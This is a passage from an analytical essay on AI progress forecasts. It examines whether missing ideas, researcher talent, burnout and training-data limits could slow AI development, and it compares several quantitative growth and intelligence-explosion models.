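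Astra's games are also evidence against the broader claim that models trained largely on text can't build a world model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a compact notation for the objects, the rules and its next moves. In a separate test that let it write and run programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game. It later added code for combat and for predicting where patrols would move, and checked its predictions against what happened.

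Marcus could take this as some support for his view, since Astra did much of the work with explicit symbols and rules. But a neural network produced those rules itself when they were useful, so developers did not have to design the hybrid system he had called for.

ARC Prize wrongly expected that models would need many more moves than people even in games they could solve. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves on average than the median person who completed the level, and it needed fewer on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize still doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

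For the same reason, LeCun's argument may still hold for machines that have to act in the physical world. Astra received each game as a small grid in which the same move always has the same effect, whereas a household robot must handle camera images, slippery objects and people who get in its way.

### Claims that still stand

Marcus is partly right about reliability. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with many of their longer tasks. The length of the tasks they can do has grown quickly, so unreliability has not stopped progress. But it determines how much supervision the work needs, and experienced researchers have limited time to supervise.

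People also still need far less language than models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 110 million by the age of 15, or roughly 150 million tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 250,000 times as much. Astra's efficiency in the games doesn't contradict this, because the games measure how quickly a finished model learns a small new task, and Astra acquired that ability through an enormous amount of training.

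The comparison changes if it includes what children see. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He takes this as a reason to train on video. It could also mean that people learn less efficiently than they seem to, though much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without sight.

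When data is plentiful, poor sample efficiency costs laboratories money but doesn't stop them. It is a more serious limit where examples are rare or expensive, as with biological experiments or the undocumented habits of a particular company. In those cases, the missing idea and the data shortage are the same problem, since a better learner would need fewer examples.

The evidence on continual learning is mixed. Keeping notes and summaries clearly helps a model learn within one game, without any change to its parameters. A model with good enough notes might learn much of a new job the same way. But the games don't test whether it would still be improving after six months, or whether it would understand its old notes as well as a person understands their own experience. Karpathy doubted that longer conversations alone would be enough, because people also turn experience into lasting knowledge.

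In October 2025 he also said that nobody would hire an AI agent as an intern, and that fixing agents' weaknesses would take about a decade. Eleven months later, OpenAI announced its "automated research intern", which can do much more than he seemed to expect so soon. But his narrower point still holds, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require the system to get better at the job as a human intern would.

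Sutskever's prediction that current methods will peter out is harder to judge because he gave no date and expected further improvement first. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026, so the methods had not petered out within a year of the interview.

### Why a missing idea has no trend line

Forecasters can extrapolate training compute because it has grown steadily for years, but they have no similar trend for predicting when someone will come up with a missing idea. Patel told Karpathy that he had no way to tell whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy answered that his estimate of a decade was an intuition based on about 15 years of seeing predictions succeed and fail.

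How long people have already waited for continual learning doesn't settle when it will be solved. One rough rule is that a wait of unknown length has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again. If the wait began in 1989, when researchers described how neural networks forget old skills as they learn new ones, the rule gives an even chance of a solution by 2063. If it began with ChatGPT in late 2022, the date is about 2030. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and the rule ignores how many more people now work on the problem.

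Test scores also give little advance warning of progress. In March 2026 every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, and extrapolating from those scores would not have produced a useful date. Alberto could extrapolate in July only because scores had already begun to rise. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and an ability that seems to need a new idea may appear without one, as LeCun's table example showed.

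A sound idea can also come too early to be useful. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Because the agents pressed keys almost at random, they rarely earned a reward and had little to learn from. Developers now train similar agents successfully by starting from a language model, which has already learned a lot about web pages. The idea needed language models, which took years of additional computing power, data and research to develop.

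## How forecasting models represent talent, data and ideas

Forecasters have no trend line for missing ideas, but their models still need assumptions about ideas, researchers and data. Often they assume that past trends will continue. They can use an equation to calculate how much a shortage would matter, though many of its inputs are rough estimates or guesses.

### Research effort and harder ideas

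Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run growth. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of training compute, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

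The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, their percentage gain shrinks each year because ideas are getting harder to find. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors. Improving computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

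In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for the same pattern in about 6,600 AI papers from 1983 to 2023. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose, which could mean that researchers need more knowledge to make a new contribution. One reader objected that students now have to publish more papers and may collaborate for that reason. Harrison agreed that he had worded his conclusion too strongly.

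Growth rates are better evidence that ideas have become harder to find. Staff and computing power at leading laboratories have each grown roughly threefold a year, while the usual estimate of algorithmic progress has stayed near threefold a year. If ideas had not become harder to find, the added staff and computing power should have made progress faster every year.

In this equation, a shortage of researchers lowers R, and a shortage of ideas means only that each improvement takes more effort. Enough effort always produces the next idea, so the equation can't represent a discovery that researchers fail to make however hard they try.

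### Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop to Jones's equation. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute to research on better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with no growth in human researchers or compute. That happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

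return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is λ/(1 − φ). If progress is steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1.

For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) goes with a rise of about 6.5 points on the index, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same factor does too.

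They had almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per capability point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59.

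Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. Because ideas are now harder to find, the laboratory needs twice the research effort to keep progress at the same percentage rate. The better algorithms add about 4.5 capability points, which multiply research effort by only about 1.5. Progress therefore slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips. Laboratories have been adding both, so progress can be very fast even when the product is below 1.

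The result is sensitive to each number. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and the gain applies to people's own work, which is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort about 1.6 times, and the product falls to 0.19. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one estimate from Epoch AI's newsletter, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the original product, which uses the full fourfold gain, rises to about 1.2.

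The 9% figure is also an average over a period when coding agents improved a lot, so the latest capability points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### When compute stays fixed

The result also depends on how easily research labour can replace research compute, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution between them. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can do everything a human researcher does, at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more copies of the system, so research labour grows without hiring. Whether this leads to explosive growth depends on the elasticity.

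The last column of the table tests each condition with invented values: φ = 0.4, λ = 0.7 and a weight on compute (γ) of two thirds.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Result with the invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.10, met |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.63, not met |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.40, not met |

When the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers of any kind eventually add almost nothing, because they have too few chips to test their ideas. Explosive growth then requires ideas to become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off the explosion. Their two estimates of the elasticity, 2.58 and −0.10, fall in opposite rows of the table.

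Tadepalli divides research into tasks instead. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and AI labour on them is unlimited, research output can be at most this many times what the human researchers would produce alone:

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − 0.61))

When AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6 times, and at 90% it is about 370 times. So an explosion is possible even though the tasks are complements, if the share left to people shrinks fast enough and AI labour also becomes cheaper. Both happened fast enough in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence.

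His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so it doesn't address the concern about untested ideas. It does show how human talent could become more important for a while. As AI labour becomes plentiful, output approaches its limit, which is proportional to the number of human researchers.

### Coding labour, research taste and experiments

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats skill in more detail, dividing research into running experiments and choosing them. In the model, coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

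Coding labour and compute are mild complements in this model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Both have diminishing returns. Four times as many programmers working in parallel count as only twice as much labour, and ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. A laboratory with unlimited AI programmers would therefore still need more chips or better taste to keep speeding up.

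The forecast has three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. The group calls this AI an Automated Coder. In the second, AI matches the best human researcher's taste, so it can do all the research by itself. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. In the fastest simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the one before. In others, self-improvement peters out, and further progress requires more compute.

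The group extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Its dates depend heavily on how much easier it assumes each doubling of the horizon becomes. According to METR, changing that one number can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Readers can infer little about talent or data from this 21-year range, since neither has changed.

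METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out this parameter and does not separate research taste from software engineering. This makes the model easier to check, but it also means the model can't be used to forecast what happens after AI overtakes the best human researchers, when an improvement in taste could matter most.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates several times. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. In November it claimed in the title of an update that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considered the evidence for shorter timelines sound but put the chance of fully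 automated AI research in 2027 below 50%.

### How much delay could burnout cause?

None of these equations has a term for exhaustion. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally skilled, and Tadepalli assumes a fixed stock of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste as a subject for future work. They also measure staff growth by head count, so exhausted employees count the same as rested ones in their calculation.

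It is still possible to put burnout into the equations as a loss of research labour. The following calculation is only an illustration and comes from none of these authors. If research effort grows by a factor g each year, labour has a weight w in it, and burnout permanently removes a share b of labour, the delay in years is:

w × ln(1/(1 − b)) / ln(g)

Suppose research effort triples yearly, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and labour has a weight of one third, close to its share of research budgets. A laboratory that loses 10% of its labour then loses 3.5% of its research effort and reaches every later level of effort about 12 days late. If chips can't make up for any of the lost labour, effort falls by the full 10% and the delay is about 35 days.

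| Lasting loss of research labour | Delay, labour weight of one third | Delay, labour indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 days | 35 days |
| 25% | 32 days | 96 days |
| 50% | 77 days | 230 days |

These delays are short because effort grows so quickly, and they don't get longer unless burnout gets worse. If exhaustion removed another 10% of labour every year, the laboratory would fall a further 12 to 35 days behind each year. Tadepalli's limit suggests that the longer delay may become more realistic as AI labour becomes plentiful, because output then depends on the people doing the remaining tasks.

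The calculation could badly understate the harm if the exhausted people are the ones who choose the experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, someone with better research taste than 99.9% of researchers gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and someone with better taste than 97.7% gets about 2.3 times as much. Suppose the first person chooses a laboratory's experiments, burns out and is replaced by the second. Each experiment then yields 37% less, which sets the laboratory back about five months, although its head count hardly changes.

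That is an extreme case, because several people usually share such decisions and the number for taste is a guess. But it shows why average hours lost are a poor guide to the effect of burnout. Jones's equation would also understate the loss of an outstanding researcher because, as Tadepalli points out, enough weaker researchers can replace that person in the equation.

### Data as one of several ceilings

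Data enters most of these models indirectly, if at all. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, is an exception. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, with these central estimates:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
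| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

Training runs could grow until they reached the lowest ceiling, which is power, at about 400 times the size of Grok 4's run. Training data would allow a run ten times larger than that, so more data would not raise this limit.

This ranking depends on what counts as data. By the 20-token rule, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, but the effective stock of human text on the indexed web is about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's higher ceiling includes images, video and audio, and nobody knows how much a trillion tokens of video would teach a model about law or programming. If video would teach it very little, text becomes the lowest of the four ceilings.

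A ceiling is also a crude way to represent a shortage. It allows no substitution, so progress continues normally until a run reaches the limit. In the training experiments, developers could repeat text, rewrite it or add parameters, but each method helped less the more they used it. A real data shortage would probably slow progress gradually, and the slowdown could begin well before a training run uses all the available data.

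Epoch AI's successor report, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), again concluded that scaling could continue to the end of the decade. Human-written text might run short before then, but reasoning models had made synthetic data more useful. The conclusion therefore depends more on how well models can generate their own training data than on how much text people have written.

In the AI Futures Project's model, data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, thinks modeling data properly would probably make the forecast a bit later. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason but mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. Data alone therefore accounts for only part of that shift of about a year and a half.

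Cunningham and colleagues include data in their diagrams as something that determines what algorithms and compute can achieve, but their calculation has no separate number for it. The figure of 6.5 capability points comes from past models, and developers usually trained the larger ones on more text as well. If the amount of text stopped growing, the same increase in compute might bring only 5 points. Each point would then have to raise research effort by 20%, rather than 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

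### Would a data shortage stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In this scenario, AI systems inside data centres improve software while the supply of chips barely changes.

Better algorithms need less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms therefore wouldn't need ever more text. But some of the past gains that forecasters call algorithmic came from better data, and Forethought accepts that such gains may become harder to get.

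Until now, developers have improved data quality mainly by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad web pages, or pay former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to imitate. Forethought calls the best data this approach can produce the "human-quality ceiling". Above that ceiling there is no expert to copy, so AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, by thinking for longer and checking the results. This takes scarce compute.

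Reinforcement learning has already passed the ceiling in some areas. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people can build tasks that train a model to outperform them. Forethought also notes that data quality has been approaching the ceiling in many areas for some time. If software progress has not slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

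The other burden, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", comes from learning techniques that are missing from human writing. Today's models handle questions about the Transformer well because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model may have only a few machine-written papers to learn from. That model might match human researchers on the old methods but fall behind them on the AI-invented ones. Developers could have AI write thousands of explanations and examples, but that would take time and compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

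Forethought concludes that these problems slow each step of the explosion by about the same proportion, so later steps are still quicker than earlier ones. An invented example shows what this conclusion depends on. Suppose each step takes two thirds as long as the last. The table gives the length of each step in months.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data problem | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
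| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
| The handicap grows by half at every step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The explosion is slower but still accelerates if the handicap stays constant, and it stops accelerating if the handicap grows by half at each step. So the disagreement is about whether good data gets steadily harder to make as AI gets further beyond human ability.

The handicap could plausibly stay constant or fall for new techniques, because every invention starts without a literature, and a system that learns from fewer examples would need less of one. The case is weaker for data quality. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, however clever the program is, but checking whether a research direction was well chosen could get harder with each step. Forethought offers no measurement to rule this out. It judges, but does not show, that data problems are unlikely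 to more than double the length of the explosion.

Some algorithms also work better when developers train larger models on more data. If algorithmic progress were only half as fast with training compute held fixed, the return to research would halve, and Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54. An explosion needs a value above 1. Forethought says this slowdown could well prevent an explosion but classifies it as a compute shortage. Where larger training runs also need more text, it is also partly a data shortage.

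The argument is also weaker for the period before an explosion. Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because the web contains plenty of code but few records of good research taste. If skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly to other tasks, laboratories may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

Forethought expects AI to learn other jobs quickly after an intelligence explosion, because by then it would have found a way to learn from far fewer examples. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share such recordings, and some skills are held by only one employee. But the larger assumption is that AI systems will find this better learning method, which several critics consider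 to be the idea that current AI lacks.

### Counting ideas

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model that counts ideas directly. It lists important insights in the history of AI with their dates and uses the past rate of discovery to predict future insights. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found.

Suppose a list contains 120 insights and researchers find two more each year. If those 120 are 80% of what general AI requires, the remaining 30 will take 15 years, but if they are 50%, the remaining 120 will take 60 years. The forecast depends almost entirely on a share that nobody knows, because people can usually tell which ideas were necessary only after they have succeeded. Ideas also differ greatly in value. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain over the older type of network,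 so counting it as one insight among many would be misleading.

In 2021 Tom Davidson took a different approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked what chance someone should give to AI that can do all human intellectual work if they knew only how long researchers had tried without success. His starting rule was:

chance of success next year = 1/(n + 1/p)

Here n is the number of years of failure, and p is the chance of success in the first year. Davidson started the count in 1956, when researchers founded the field, and used 1/300 as a central value for p. By 2020 the field had failed for 64 years, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 364. The same rule gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036.

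He then counted research effort instead of years. This raised the estimate to about 8%, because the field was growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the AI research ever done. Talent matters in this calculation because more research provides more chances to find whatever is missing, and this holds without any claim about what researchers will discover.

Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be revised with other evidence. The rule does not account for how capable AI already is, so it gives the same result whether researchers are close to success or have made no progress. It also leaves out burnout and skill unless the user adjusts the measure of research effort.

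Forecasts based on compute usually represent missing ideas only as uncertainty. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person. Her reference points ranged from the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs during childhood to the roughly 10^41 she estimated for all of evolution. A forecaster who thinks an important idea is missing can put more weight on the higher numbers. Cotra also assigned a 10% probability to none of the reference points being enough.

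Her median date was 2050. Later models of this type also included AI's effect on its own development. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson's 2023 model originally gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034. The dates moved because compute and efficiency grew faster than the developers expected, and the models count that growth as progress towards general AI. The newer data does not show that researchers have found the missing ideas.

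Needing ten times as much compute adds only about 1.4 years if training compute grows fivefold a year. If progress requires an idea that compute can't replace, such as a way to keep learning after training, the delay could be much longer or shorter. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he considers continual learning and data efficiency especially plausible limits. He accounts for them by judgement, outside the equations.

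Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more useful way to represent an idea that AI fails to find. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by 49.5%, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls until someone improves the other process. Nobody has measured which parts of AI development AI would fail to improve.

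### The models compared

| Model | Talent | Data | Ideas | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff, weighted by their share of spending | In the diagrams, but without a number of its own | Each improvement takes more effort | Research taste, burnout |
| Whitfill and Wu | Equally skilled researchers, who may or may not replace compute | None | Each improvement takes more or less effort | Data, differences in skill |
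| Tadepalli | People do the tasks that AI can't | None | Each improvement takes more effort | Data, compute for experiments |
| AI Futures Project | Coding labour and research taste, separately | Improves in proportion to algorithms | New gains become harder, but better taste helps | A separate data shortage, burnout |
| Epoch AI's 2030 analyses | None | One of several ceilings | Existing methods keep working | Research labour, gradual shortages |
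| Forethought | AI replaces human researchers | Slows each step by a similar proportion | AI finds better ways to learn | A measured size for the slowdown |
| Median Group | Only through the past rate of discovery | None | A count of necessary insights | Differences in the value of insights |
| Davidson's 2021 prior | More research gives more chances of success | None | An unknown chance of success | How capable AI already is |
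| Cotra's 2020 forecast | Only through past algorithmic progress | Part of the training requirement | A wide range of compute requirements | AI's effect on research, ideas that compute can't replace |
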